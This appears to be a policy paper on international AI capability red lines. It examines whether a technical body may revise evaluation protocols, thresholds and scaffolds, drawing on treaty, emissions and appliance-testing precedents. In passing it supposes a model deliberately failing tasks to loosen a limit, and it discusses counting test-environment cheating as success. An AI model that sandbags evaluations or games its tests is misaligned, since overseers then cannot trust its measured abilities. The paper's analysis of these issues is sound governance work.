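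The way the dispute ended would be harder to reproduce in AI testing. CORRTEX measured the energy of the explosion without relying on P waves, and the physics was the same at every site. Nobody can measure an AI model's ability without elicitation, so there is no agreed instrument for settling a disagreement between two protocols. A single correction also worked reasonably well for a whole test site, whereas Starace's results show that a new scaffold can raise one model's score and lower another's.

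### What counted as testing "in an ABM mode"

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range nuclear missiles. It allowed both countries to build defences against aircraft and shorter-range missiles. To stop either side from secretly using these against long-range missiles, Article VI barred giving them that ability and barred testing them "in an ABM mode". The treaty did not say how fast a target had to be for a test to count as one in ABM mode.

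Each government could therefore accuse the other based on its own interpretation. In a 1987 directive, Reagan found that the Soviets had "probably" violated the ban because they had often operated air-defence and missile-defence equipment at the same time, but he admitted that the evidence was insufficient for a full assessment. The accusation depended on how much a radar had to do during a test of other missile-defence equipment before it counted as being tested itself.

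In the 1990s the problem became practical for the United States, which wanted to build better defences against shorter-range missiles. In September 1997 it signed two agreed statements with Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. These allowed interceptors with speeds up to 3 kilometres a second if their owners never tested them against a target faster than 5 kilometres a second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. The same target limits applied to faster interceptors, but the statements did not settle whether every such system was lawful. Warheads from intercontinental missiles travel at roughly 7 kilometres a second, well above the speed cap.

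The Clinton administration presented the talks as a clarification of existing terms. Congress had anticipated this with a 1994 law, under which an agreement that substantively modified the treaty could bind the United States only if the president used the treaty-making power, which requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. In 1997 Clinton promised to submit the statements to the Senate. New START later included a similar test, about substantive rights, in its own text.

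Critics disagreed about which way the line had moved. Many Republican senators objected that the statements extended the treaty to defences it had never covered. Supporters of arms control worried that an interceptor tested only against slower targets might still be able to hit some strategic missiles, which would weaken the ban. Both objections assumed that the numbers did more than clarify the treaty's original wording.

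Clinton never submitted the statements to the Senate, where they had little prospect of winning a two-thirds vote. Russia's parliament approved them in 2000, but provided that a separate arms reduction treaty would not take effect unless the United States approved them too. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, and the statements never took effect.

An AI agreement could face the same difficulty in a national parliament. Suppose a treaty barred systems "capable of serious cyberattacks", and the technical body later specified that this meant solving half of a named set of hacking tasks. Some legislators would say this threshold was stricter than they had intended, and others would say it was looser. A treaty rule letting the technical body set the number would not remove the objection if domestic law required the legislature's consent to any substantive change.

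The ABM rule was easier to enforce than a rule about AI ability would be, because it prohibited an act. Armed forces are reluctant to rely on a missile defence they have never tried, so a cap on test targets also limited what either side could confidently use. Outsiders can also measure a target's speed and range. But AI models can acquire abilities that nobody has tested for, and a rule against running the hardest tests would leave those abilities in place and make them harder to find.

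### European car emissions on the road

The European Union's Euro 6 standard limits nitrogen oxide emissions from diesel cars to 80 milligrams per kilometre. The EU legislature, made up of the Parliament and the Council, set this limit in a 2007 regulation. It left the testing procedures to the European Commission, which had to revise them if they no longer reflected real driving. An AI technical body charged with keeping its protocol up to date would have a similar job.

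Until 2016 testers measured emissions only in a laboratory. In September 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of breaching emissions standards, and the company admitted installing software that detected laboratory tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. Later checks found that almost all recent light diesel vehicles far exceeded the limits in real use.

The Commission responded in 2016 with an additional test on the road, using portable equipment. It multiplied the limit by a "conformity factor" to produce a value that a car must not exceed:

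road limit = conformity factor × 80

Manufacturers could ask for a temporary factor of 2.1, which allowed 168 milligrams. The permanent factor was 1.5, or 120 milligrams, and the Commission justified the extra 0.5 as an allowance for error in the portable equipment. New models also had to pass the laboratory test at 80. A hypothetical car that emitted 70 milligrams in the laboratory and 150 on the road would pass under the temporary factor and fail under the permanent one.

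Paris, Brussels and Madrid, which all restricted traffic to reduce pollution, sued on the grounds that the Commission had no power to weaken the legislature's limit. The Commission answered that the factors were only statistical and technical corrections (Tatì 2020, *Cities' Legal Actions in the EU*). The General Court, the EU's lower court, found that the factors amounted to a different limit in practice because they determined whether a car passed.

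The General Court of the European Union summarises the judges' reasoning in *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris* (2018). The limit of 80 was an "essential element" of the 2007 regulation, so only the legislature could amend it. The regulation required cars to meet that limit in real driving, and therefore in a road test. The Commission therefore had no power to change the limit by applying correction factors. The judges added that technical reasons might justify some adjustment, but a gap this large made it impossible to know whether a car met the standard.

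The arithmetic supports them on the last point. If the portable equipment could overstate emissions by half, a car that measured 120 might be emitting only the limit of 80, so a factor of 1.5 can be a margin for error. With a factor of 2.1, a car that measured 168 could pass, even though it would be emitting at least 112. That factor must therefore include something besides a margin for error.

The court annulled only the values and left the new test in place. To avoid disruption, it kept the values in effect for up to twelve months after any appeal failed. Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. They argued, as an AI technical body might, that a way of checking a limit is not the limit. Cars still had to pass the old test, they said, so adding another test, however lenient, could not have weakened anything. The car manufacturers' association added that the factors made it possible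 to compare two different sets of data.

Bobek (2021), in *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek delivered on 10 June 2021*, rejected these arguments. An advocate general advises the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which need not follow the advice. Bobek accepted that testing procedures and factors are normally non-essential, especially when each is considered alone. But he thought a test could be so lenient that it made the limit impossible to check or allowed cars to exceed it routinely. Excessively high parameters could therefore amount to an indirect or "surreptitious" amendment. Whether these values went that far was a question of fact for the lower court, and he saw no sign that it had distorted the evidence.

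Bobek's answer to the argument about the two tests depended on what the new rules should be compared with. The road test probably improved on what cars were doing in 2016, but the Commission had also given manufacturers permission to exceed the legal limit of 80 mg/km. Bobek compared the rules with the legal limit because, once a breach comes to light, the law is supposed to return to the requirement that existed all along.

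The Court of Justice did not decide the question. On 13 January 2022 it held that the cities could not bring the case, according to the summary by Climate Case Chart, a database of climate lawsuits. The EU rules on approving vehicles govern their sale and registration and leave cities free to restrict traffic, so the Commission's rules did not directly affect the cities' legal position. The Court set aside the 2018 judgment, so the annulment never took effect.

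The General Court's ruling is no longer binding, but its reasoning can still be persuasive because the higher court set the judgment aside without deciding whether the Commission had exceeded its powers. Bobek found no legal error in that part of the judgment, and even the Commission agreed that the limit itself was an essential element. A later court could adopt the General Court's reasoning, but it could equally accept the Commission's. Outside the EU, the reasoning applies only by analogy, since no general rule of treaty law divides agreements into essential and non-essential elements.

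A technical body that raises the threshold when it adopts a tougher protocol, so that the same models stay barred, would be doing much the same as the Commission did with its factors. If the red line is method-independent, the higher threshold is an unauthorised amendment under the General Court's reasoning. If it is method-defined, the higher threshold preserves it, and applying the old number to the new protocol would be the amendment. The General Court could choose between these readings because the 2007 regulation referred to real driving. A tribunal would have less basis for choosing if a treaty did not mention the conditions of use.

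Developers and their home governments would oppose a revision that was too strict, but they have little reason to oppose one that is too lenient. Bobek noted that the EU often works out technical rules with the industry concerned. If only the industry can challenge those rules in court, the rule-maker's safest course is to write rules the industry likes. The cities had a reason to complain about leniency, but the Court of Justice ruled their challenge inadmissible.

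### American limits on factory pollution

American courts approached the same problem through the procedures that agencies must follow. The Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set emission limits for industry. In 1971 the agency limited the dust that new cement plants could release. It based the limit partly on tests at existing plants and prescribed a procedure for checking whether new plants complied.

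In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), manufacturers complained that the EPA had disclosed the details of its tests too late for proper comment, and questioned how the agency had run the tests. The federal appeals court in Washington sent the standard back to the EPA for further explanation. It held that an agency should not base a rule on data that only the agency knows. It also said that a significant difference between the techniques used to set and enforce a standard raises serious questions about the standard's validity.

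The decision did not prevent the EPA from using a different test or require it to change the limit. After the agency supplied more reasons, the same court upheld the cement standard in 1975. The manufacturers got an answer to their objections and a right to see the evidence, but they did not get a weaker limit.

An AI threshold has the same weakness if the studies behind it used one kind of elicitation and the annex uses another. If negotiators based the number on a study of people using a simple chatbot, and the technical body then tests models with ten attempts and an elaborate scaffold, the number no longer matches the evidence. Under the court's approach, the body would have to explain why the number still made sense and show states its trial results before adopting the protocol. Full disclosure is riskier here than it was for cement tests, because developers could train their models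 on published tasks. The body could publish its scaffold, budget and scores but keep the tasks secret.

*Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000) concerned how often large polluters had to test their emissions. The Clean Air Act requires these polluters to hold operating permits, and the EPA's rules required permits to add periodic monitoring where the underlying standard had none. In 1998 the agency issued guidance telling state officials to check whether existing monitoring was adequate and to require more if it was not. Power companies and industry groups objected that the guidance applied even to standards that already required regular tests.

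The court agreed with the companies, observing that changing how compliance is measured can make the limit itself stricter. It found that the EPA had in effect amended its rule, which it could not do in a guidance document without the public notice and comment that rule-making requires. Although the agency had described the document as non-binding, its wording left state officials little choice, and the court set the whole document aside.

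A change in monitoring alone can tighten a limit in practice. Suppose a factory exceeds its pollution limit for 2% of the year. An annual test at a random hour has a 2% chance of catching it, while a monitor that records every hour would find about 175 violations. An owner who had relied on the annual test to stay in compliance would have to buy better equipment, even though the permitted level had not changed.

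AI test scores also vary from one run to the next, so the frequency of testing can affect a model's legal status. Suppose the threshold is 50 and a model's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 4. The model has about an 11% chance of reaching 50 on a single test. If the technical body moves from one test at release to a test every three months, and any score of 50 or more counts as a breach, the chance of a breach within two years rises to 59%, even though the tasks, scaffold and threshold are unchanged. Averaging the results would avoid most of the increase, but that is also a choice about the protocol.

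The remedy in both American cases was a better procedure, with disclosure and a chance to comment. The EPA could still adopt the stricter monitoring over the companies' objections because Congress had already given it authority over them. A technical body has only the authority that states have granted it, so a finding that a new method had tightened the limit would also raise the question of whether those states had agreed to let the body tighten it.

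## Can the test be improved without moving the line?

The American courts in those two cases could send a rule back for better reasons or a fairer procedure, but they had no formula for adjusting a limit to a new test. Congress and the negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, each decided in advance how to handle a change in method. American appliance law requires the regulator to convert the limit so that it stays about as strict as before. The Kyoto Protocol keeps the old method in use for every target that countries have already accepted.

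### Converting the limit

Water heaters, refrigerators and many other appliances sold in the United States must meet minimum efficiency standards, and the Energy Department prescribes the tests. Federal law (42 U.S.C. § 6293, *Test procedures*) requires the energy secretary to review each test at least every seven years and to amend it if a revised test would better measure efficiency in typical use without being too burdensome to run.

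Under subsection (e), which dates from 1987, the secretary must work out how much the new test would change the measured efficiency of existing products. If the results would change, the secretary must amend the standard in the same proceeding. The department tests a representative sample of products that "minimally comply" with the old standard, and their average result under the new test becomes the new standard. Models already in use that met the old standard count as meeting the new one, and so do later versions with the same efficiency.

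The conversion is called a crosswalk, a word the U.S. Department of Energy used in a heading of its 2024 water-heater rule (Federal Register, 2024). The department's *Energy Conservation Program for Consumer Products and Certain Commercial and Industrial Equipment* (2016) describes an early example. Until 1990, the test for water heaters drew no hot water. The department replaced it with a 24-hour test that draws water six times, tried the new test on representative heaters, and changed the minimum efficiency for electric models from 0.95 − 0.00132V to 0.93 − 0.00132V, where V is the tank's volume in gallons. The minimum for a 50-gallon electric heater fell from 0.884 to 0.864, although the department was not trying to permit less efficient heaters.

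Harder tests can lower the ratings of other appliances too. According to *2023 Energy Efficiency Standards*, from the manufacturers' trade association AHRI, the current test for air conditioners uses up to five times as much external static pressure (the resistance the fan must overcome) as the old one. This lowers the ratings, so without a conversion the old minimum would have become stricter.

An appliance must score above a minimum and an AI model would have to score below a maximum, but the conversion works the same way. In the five-model example, A scored 62 under the old protocol and 81 under the new one, and B scored 48 and 66. No model scored exactly 50, so the technical body has to estimate what such a model would score on the new test. Drawing a straight line between A and B gives

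66 + (50 − 48)/(62 − 48) × (81 − 66) ≈ 68.

With the threshold at 68, only A is in breach, as before.

The statutory method gives a slightly different threshold, 66. It averages the new scores of products that minimally comply, and B is the only model just under the old line. A score equal to the threshold counts as a breach, so the conversion would bar the one model it was based on. With a larger sample, if the results spread evenly around their average, about half of the sampled products would fail the new standard, which is one reason existing models need an exemption.

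The treaty would also have to authorise the conversion, or the higher number could meet the same objection as the European Commission's conformity factors.

### Model F

The conversion barred the same models as before because all five models kept their order. Suppose a sixth model, F, scored 45 under the old protocol and 84 under the new one. It gained 39 points, while none of the others gained more than 19.

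F used to comply and A did not. The new threshold would have to be no higher than 81 to keep A in breach and above 84 to keep F compliant, which is impossible. In general, a single threshold can preserve every verdict only if the highest new score among the compliant models is below the lowest new score among those in breach.

The technical body could choose between these outcomes:

| Rule under the new protocol | A (81) | B (66) | F (84) |
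|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 68 | In breach | Compliant | In breach |
| Threshold of 85 | Compliant | Compliant | Compliant |
| Threshold of 68, with an exemption for models that complied before | In breach | Compliant | Exempt |

The first rule stops F's developer from selling a product that had been lawful, and the second legalizes a banned model. The third is closest to American appliance law, and it keeps the highest-scoring model on sale while barring a weaker one.

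The Energy Department faced the same problem when it converted its water-heater standards in 2016. A separate 2012 law required a single measure of efficiency for these heaters and a mathematical conversion that would not affect the minimum requirements. There were 756 models on the market, so the department tested a subset and fitted equations to the results. Two electric heaters with the same published size, power, hot-water output and efficiency got different efficiency results under the new test. The department concluded that no reasonable set of equations could exactly predict the result for every heater.

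It compared the results with its converted standards, including these:

| Type of heater | Models tested | Below the converted standard | Of those, also below the old standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, with a tank, high use | 61 | 9 | 6 |
| Electric, with a tank, low use | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Gas, tankless | 53 | 5 | 4 |

Seven of these 127 models therefore met the old standard but failed the converted one. The U.S. Department of Energy acknowledged that one could see this as changing the standard for those models, but answered that Congress had asked for a conversion and that some models inevitably cross the line when a single equation covers a whole class. It therefore took "standard" to mean the average efficiency required across a class of products. Heaters first sold before 13 July 2015 could still qualify under the old measure if their design had not changed.

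Preserving an average is reasonable across hundreds of water heaters from competing firms, but it is less reassuring with six AI models. A government whose only leading model is F would see that model banned while the technical body claimed that the limit was the same. The exemption is also riskier for AI. An old water heater wastes some energy until it wears out, but an exempt AI model could keep the ability that the red line was supposed to exclude. Developers would also have a reason to release models early, before a tougher protocol took effect.

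Separate conversions for different types of product might reduce the errors. The U.S. Department of Energy's equations for water heaters vary by fuel, among other things, and it used translation equations for top-loading and front-loading commercial clothes washers (U.S. Department of Energy, 2014). In AI, the natural groups would be companies, because Starace found a clear gain from the planner, actor and rater on the harder questions only in Anthropic's models. A separate conversion for Anthropic would fit those results better but would give one company's models a different legal limit.

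### How many models a conversion needs

A conversion needs several models near the old threshold, because the new protocol may raise a score of 20 much less than a score of 50. Suppose the technical body had only models C, D and E. The nearest two, C and D, scored 41 and 30 under the old protocol and 58 and 39 under the new one. Extending a straight line through them up to 50 gives a new threshold of about 74 instead of 68. A later model that scored 70 would be legal if the threshold were 74 but banned if it were 68.

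Models near the line also have to agree reasonably well about how much the new protocol adds. If their gains have a standard deviation of σ, and the technical body averages n independent models, the standard error of the average is

σ / √n.

The technical body needs about (σ/e)² models to bring the standard error down to e points, where σ is the standard deviation of the gains across models. Starace's results give a rough estimate of σ. On the harder questions, with crashed runs counted as wrong, the five models' gains had a standard deviation of about 5 points when the planner, actor and rater replaced the simplest scaffold, and about 10 points when the plan-first scaffold did. For a standard error of 2 points, the technical body would need about 6 models in the first case and 23 in the second, all close to the threshold.

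These estimates are loose because five models are too few to measure the spread well. Three of the five also come from one company, so they may respond to a scaffold in similar ways. Data from easy tasks also can't safely be applied to hard ones. With the faulty runs excluded, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffolds was 3 points on the easier questions and 28 on the harder ones.

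Few red lines would have that many models near them. METR's revised task set in January covered 14 models, from versions of GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, and only a few could have been close to any one limit. A red line set above all existing models would have none near it at first. If the agreement works, there will also be few models above the line, because developers will stop releasing models that exceed it. The technical body could ask developers to preserve barred models for testing, or it could test the copies developers save during training, but copies of one model are less informative than models from different companies.

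Conversion is therefore most practical for a low threshold that several developers have already reached, or for a revision that affects models almost equally. For a limit at the frontier of AI ability, the technical body would usually have to guess at the conversion.

Water-heater regulators could use engineering knowledge to fill such gaps. When no tankless electric heater on sale was close to the minimum, the Energy Department assumed a recovery efficiency of 0.93, and a manufacturer agreed with that figure. For large heaters that power companies can control remotely, the department extended its equations for smaller electric heaters. The manufacturer Rheem objected that the larger ones might behave differently. The department answered that they differed in scale, not technology, and an 80-gallon heater it had tested scored 0.94 against a proposed minimum of 0.92. No equivalent theory predicts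 how much a more capable AI model will gain from a new scaffold.

Small samples also give individual companies more influence. After a maker of oil-fired heaters sent the department two test results for one of its models, the department recalculated the conversion with those results included. The final minimum for that model, 0.64, equalled the average of the company's results. The department refused manufacturers' requests for reductions of 0.01 or 0.02 in several other classes.

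In the AI example, adding F to the sample has a larger effect. If the technical body counts B and F as the models just under the old line, the average of their new scores is 75, up from 66 for B alone. F would still be in breach, but a new model that scored 70 would be legal. If F had scored low on the old test by deliberately failing tasks, its deception would have loosened the limit for everyone else. Leaving F out might be sensible, but the experts would need to set a rule for excluding outliers before they knew whose models it would exclude.

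### Keeping the old method until the next commitment

The Kyoto Protocol required no conversion. Under the treaty (United Nations, 1997), industrialised countries accepted limits on their total greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. The treaty adds different gases together using global warming potentials, which measure how much warming a tonne of each gas causes compared with a tonne of carbon dioxide. Scientists regularly update these figures and the methods for estimating emissions.

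Article 5 of the Kyoto Protocol requires the parties to review the methods for estimating emissions and the global warming potentials, and to revise them where appropriate. But a revision to either applies only to commitment periods "adopted subsequent to that revision". It therefore does not affect a target that countries have already agreed, even if the commitment period has not yet begun.

In an invented example, a country is allowed to emit the equivalent of 500 million tonnes of carbon dioxide over five years. Each year it emits 90 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 0.4 million tonnes of methane. If methane's global warming potential is 20, the five-year total is 490 million tonnes and the country complies. If scientists raise the potential to 28 halfway through, the total would be 506 million with the new figure, and the country would be in breach. Under Article 5 the old potential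 still applies, so the country complies. Countries take the new potential into account when they negotiate the next target.

Under Article 3(9), countries set later targets by amending the treaty's Annex B. They had to start considering those targets at least seven years before the first period ended. The scientists could therefore improve the method without changing an existing target, and the governments still had to agree to the next one.

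The treaty did allow one kind of early use. Under Article 3(4), countries were to decide how to count additional activities involving farm soils, land use and forests. These decisions applied from the second period, but a country could use them in the first for activities that had taken place since 1990. Giving an AI developer's government the same choice would be risky, because the government would probably adopt a new protocol early only when the developer's models did better under it.

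An AI agreement could borrow the freeze by setting thresholds for fixed terms of, say, two years. During each term, the old protocol would decide the verdicts while testers also ran the new one. Governments would have both sets of scores when they chose the next term's threshold, so they would not need a precise conversion and would already know about F.

Until then, F would remain legal with a score of 84 on the better test. Kyoto's first commitment period lasted five years, which suited the pace of change in power stations and factories, but AI developers release new models far more often, and a five-year freeze could outlast several generations of them. If the period ended before governments agreed on a new threshold, there might be no limit at all, unless the old one continued by default. A red line of unlimited duration has no next commitment period, so a freeze written in Kyoto's words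 would keep the old protocol in force indefinitely.

### If the old test missed real danger

Both techniques protect states from a stricter limit they never chose, but they can also preserve a mistake. Suppose the technical body adopts the new protocol because the old one failed to show that model B could help an unskilled person break into a company's network. If the body converts the threshold to 68, B stays legal with its score of 66. If it keeps the threshold at 50, B is barred, but so is C, and no government has decided to make the red line stricter.

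Supporters of a conversion can argue that it roughly preserves the bargain the states ratified, because each government could estimate the cost to its own companies only from scores on the old test. A conversion also makes better testing easier to adopt. If every improvement threatened to ban existing products, developers would have a reason to hide effective prompting methods, and their governments would have a reason to resist new protocols. Lawmakers can still tighten the limit openly. Section 6293(e)(4) preserves the energy secretary's separate duty to issue new standards, and the department must review a standard within six years of setting it. An AI agreement could require a review much sooner.

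The opposing argument is that a red line is supposed to exclude something intolerable. A water-heater standard balances savings against costs, so keeping the old balance for a few more years does limited harm. But if an AI test has missed a serious danger, converting the threshold gives legal approval to models that the technical body now knows are dangerous. Before the revision, governments could say they had no evidence about B. Afterwards, they would need a new agreement to ban a danger they thought they had already banned, and B's government could delay that agreement.

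Whether the threshold stays at 50 or rises to 68 on the new test should depend on why the negotiators chose 50. If they chose it because a study found that models with that score on the old test gave attackers a certain amount of help, the number already accounts for the old test's weaknesses. A score of 68 on the new test should then mark about the same amount of help, provided the study's participants used the models as attackers do now. But if the negotiators chose 50 because they thought no model should be able to complete half of the listed attacks, a threshold of 68 would allow models to complete up to about two-thirds of them.

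In the earlier example, repeating the study with the tools attackers have now gave a threshold of 60. That threshold bars B and allows C, whereas the crosswalk allows both and the unchanged number bars both.

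## Which protocol changes should need every state's consent?

A conversion or a freeze can soften the effect of a revision, but negotiators still have to decide which revisions the technical body may make alone and which need full consent, meaning agreement by each state through its own treaty-making process. Existing treaties and the AI drafts suggest five tests:

- By nature: a revision needs consent unless it is technical, meaning that it concerns how testers measure a model and not what states may not do. The Chemical Weapons Convention's simplified procedure works this way.
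- By effect: a revision needs consent if it changes any verdict. New START's rule on "substantive rights or obligations" is close to this.
- By purpose: a revision needs consent if it changes what the treaty is for. Both drafts linked to MIRI rely on this test.
- By list: a revision needs consent if it touches something the treaty reserves by name, as the Chemical Weapons Convention reserves its rules on challenge inspections.
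- By range: a revision needs consent if it goes outside bounds fixed in the treaty. Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol come closest, although that treaty limits which substances the parties may adjust and not how far.

### Nine revisions

Suppose a treaty aims to stop AI systems from enabling serious cyberattacks. Its threshold is 50 out of 100 hacking tasks, and its protocol allows one run per task with 5 million tokens. The five models from the earlier example score 62, 48, 41, 30 and 18, so only A is in breach, and B is just under the threshold.

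For the list test, suppose the treaty requires every state's consent to change the hazards it covers, the threshold or the testers' access to models. For the range test, suppose it lets the technical body set a budget of up to 20 million tokens, up to ten runs per task and a threshold from 45 to 55.

In the table, "Body" means the technical body may decide alone, and "States" means the revision needs every state's consent. "Depends" means the answer varies with the models' scores, and "Silent" means the treaty sets no bound on the item.

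| Revision | Nature | Effect | Purpose | List | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a broken scorer | Body | Depends | Body | Body | Silent |
| Replace leaked tasks | Body | Depends | Body | Body | Silent |
| Run each task nine times | Body | Depends | Body | Body | Body |
| Raise the token budget tenfold | Body | States | Body | Body | States |
| Adopt a new scaffold | Body | States | Body | Body | Silent |
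| Let testers fine-tune the model | Disputed | States | Body | States | Silent |
| Count cheating as success | Body | States | Disputed | Body | Silent |
| Lower the threshold to 45 | States | States | Body | States | Body |
| Add biological weapons as a hazard | States | Depends | States | States | Silent |

The entries under "Effect" assume that a bigger budget, a new scaffold, fine-tuning and a new rule on cheating would raise scores by about as much as researchers have found possible. B would be in breach with only two more points.

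### Where the tests disagree

The effect test gives odd results for routine repairs. If a repaired scorer gives B credit for two tasks that were wrongly marked as failed, and this puts B in breach, every member state's parliament would have to approve the repair. If B had scored 40, the same repair would need nobody's approval. A developer could also release a model just below the line to delay later revisions.

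The problem is which models to count. In the notation used earlier, moving from protocol P to protocol P′ puts a model m in breach when

s(m, P) < T ≤ s(m, P′).

If m can be any model that someone might build, almost every repair changes a verdict. If m can only be a model already on sale, the test fails when the red line is far above current models. A new protocol that doubled every score would change no verdict when adopted, but it could bar models released a year later. Likewise, if no current model has biological weapons ability, the technical body could add a whole new prohibition on it without changing a verdict.

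The effect of running each task more often depends on how testers combine the results. Suppose B's total score has a mean of 48 and a standard deviation of 4 across runs. B then has about a 31% chance of reaching 50 on a single run. If testers average nine runs, the chance falls to 7%. If they instead count a breach when any one of the nine runs reaches 50, it rises to 96%. Both methods comply with a limit of ten runs, so a treaty that limits the number of runs also has to fix the rule for combining them.

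The token budget suits a range test better because tokens can be counted and a parliament can read the upper bound before it ratifies. The technical body could on its own raise the budget fourfold, but a tenfold increase would go back to the states. But a bound can become outdated. AISI was still finding gains at 100 million tokens, so testers held to 20 million would miss abilities that a well-funded attacker could use.

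The two tests disagree most sharply about the new scaffold. The change is technical if judged by its nature, because a scaffold is software that testers use, and the prohibition and the threshold stay the same. It is substantive if judged by its effect, because even a small change in software can produce a large gain, and a gain as large as some that Starace measured could put a model in breach.

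A list doesn't help much with scaffolds. If the treaty reserved them, testers would need ratification to fix a faulty search tool, and if it didn't, the technical body could adopt any scaffold. A range is also weak because scaffolds have no useful unit. Neither code length nor the number of tools predicts the gain, and the same scaffold can help one model far more than another. Drafters could instead limit how far a revision may move the scores of a set of reference models. This effect test with a margin works even when no model is near the threshold.

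Fine-tuning, the extra training that testers may give a model, is a method of measurement, but it also requires new access to the model. An AI treaty could follow the IAEA's approach by putting access on its list of changes that need every state's consent. Fine-tuning also produces a slightly different model from the one on sale. That matters little if the weights are public, because anyone can repeat the training. If the weights are private, the result shows what the developer, or someone who stole the weights, could do with the model.

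Counting cheating as success raised METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol more than twentyfold, even though it looks like a bookkeeping rule. The purpose test gives no clear answer here, because breaking into the test environment is arguably the ability that a treaty against cyberattacks bans. A list protects states only against the changes its drafters foresaw, and the imaginary drafters didn't think to reserve the scoring rule, so the decision goes to the technical body.

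Lowering the threshold is the only revision in the table that openly changes the limit. It still passes the purpose test, because a stricter limit serves the same aim. It also passes the range test, but only because the states accepted in advance that the figure might fall to 45.

### What the states agreed to

The argument for letting the technical body adopt stronger elicitation on its own assumes that the red line does not depend on the test method. A government has no legitimate interest in a breach staying hidden, so it has no claim to be consulted when testers get better at finding one. The Court of Arbitration for Sport reasoned similarly when it upheld Nesta Carter's disqualification.

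Unanimous consent is also hard to get. If each of 50 states is 99% likely to accept a revision, and they decide independently, the chance that all accept is 0.99^50, or about 61%. With 193 states it is 14%. Governments do not decide independently, but a single refusal blocks the revision. The government most likely to refuse is the one whose companies' models would fail the new test.

This argument assumes that the ability can be defined apart from the test. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, doubts that anyone can do this yet. The paper is mainly about when states should relax a limit on training compute, but it considers capability restrictions as an alternative and notes that they lack an "adversarially robust specification", meaning a definition that holds up when developers try to get around it.

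A high score is also weaker evidence than a banned substance in a urine sample. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews recent treaty proposals and describes an argument by a researcher named Righetti. A model that does badly on a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous. It may answer biology questions correctly and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti recommends tests whose results would plainly justify a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts can carry out the dangerous task. More models do well under a tougher protocol, and some of them will be harmless. The technical body therefore needs evidence that the new method produces higher scores and that those scores indicate danger.

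On the opposing view, the states accepted only the burden that the known test imposed, because that was what their parliaments could weigh when they ratified. If a technical body can later multiply that burden by changing a scaffold, the states have in effect given it the power to set the limit.

Finke adds a practical reason to seek states' consent. Governments' views of AI's risks and benefits are likely to change faster than their views in other fields, and states are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little control. If a council of experts decided when to relax a limit, governments might weigh unemployment against rogue AI differently from the council, or be more or less cautious. The prospect of such disagreements would make them less willing to join. Finke therefore recommends that a new organisation propose the conditions for relaxing the limit and that the parties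 agree to them. The same reasoning applies to a body that can tighten a limit by revising its test.

This second position has three weaknesses. First, the burden was never fixed, because a government that signs a ban on an ability knows that its companies' next models may fail even the original test. The complaint is therefore stronger for models already on sale than for models not yet built. Second, unanimity restricts the states it is meant to protect. Finke rates an agreement that can end only when every party agrees as low on preserving sovereignty, since each state can block changes but can also have its own proposals blocked. Third, a government that knows its own model is dangerous could withhold consent to keep the old test in force.

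How much consent a revision needs should also depend on how easily a state can leave, because a state that cannot realistically leave has a stronger claim to be asked. Finke proposes that a state be able to withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, which is shorter than most of the notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements. A government that dislikes a new protocol could then leave fairly quickly. The draft by Scher and colleagues makes leaving much slower and more burdensome.

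The first position is more convincing for methods that anyone could have used when the treaty was signed, such as a larger token budget, and the second for tools that came later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) treats improved scaffolding as a change in the outside threat that can call for new safeguards even when the model's capabilities stay constant. On that account, the danger has grown, which is a reason to act, but the developer's government didn't break its promise when the model was released.

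The seriousness of the harm a red line is meant to prevent also matters. Finke ranks accuracy about the risk above sovereignty when states fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. That ranking concerns the conditions for relaxing a compute limit, but a government that afraid would probably also accept a stronger technical body. It might not accept one for a red line against financial fraud.

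Neither argument justifies letting the technical body weaken a test on its own. Stelling and colleagues assessed the safety policies of twelve AI companies, which set their own limits and can revise them without asking anyone. They found that some commitments had weakened over time, and that outsiders could not easily tell legitimate adaptation from backsliding without a log of the changes and the reasons for them. A technical body that depends on companies for access to models could come under similar pressure to weaken its tests.

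A new scaffold can strengthen a protocol for some models and weaken it for others. Starace's plan-first scaffold, for example, raised most models' scores but lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's. Such a change would be hard to classify under a rule that lets the body strengthen a protocol but requires every state's consent to weaken it.

### Decisions without breaches, and consent in advance

States could avoid part of the argument by agreeing that a test result will oblige them to make a decision but not put anyone in breach. Scher and colleagues use evaluations this way, to inform later changes to their compute limits. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty in which a compute threshold determines which models need an audit. Government AI safety institutes would then judge whether each model posed an unacceptable risk, and the state would have to pause development of any that did.

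Revising a threshold that only triggers an audit is less controversial, because it changes who gets tested and not who must stop. Scholefield and colleagues describe one proposal for states to review such a threshold at least once a year and another for revisions every couple of months. The EU's AI Act already has a threshold of this type, under which a model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties but no ban.

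A company proposal also uses thresholds as checkpoints. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI called for industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems, and the limits could change as safeguards improved and human abilities grew. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other evaluations to set common benchmarks.

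Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next at position i, then over N tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would have a lower perplexity. Testers can measure it without a scaffold or repeated attempts, so states would have much less elicitation to argue about. They would still have to agree on the text and how to divide it into tokens. Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model can do with hacking tools, so a new scaffold could make a model much more dangerous without changing its perplexity.

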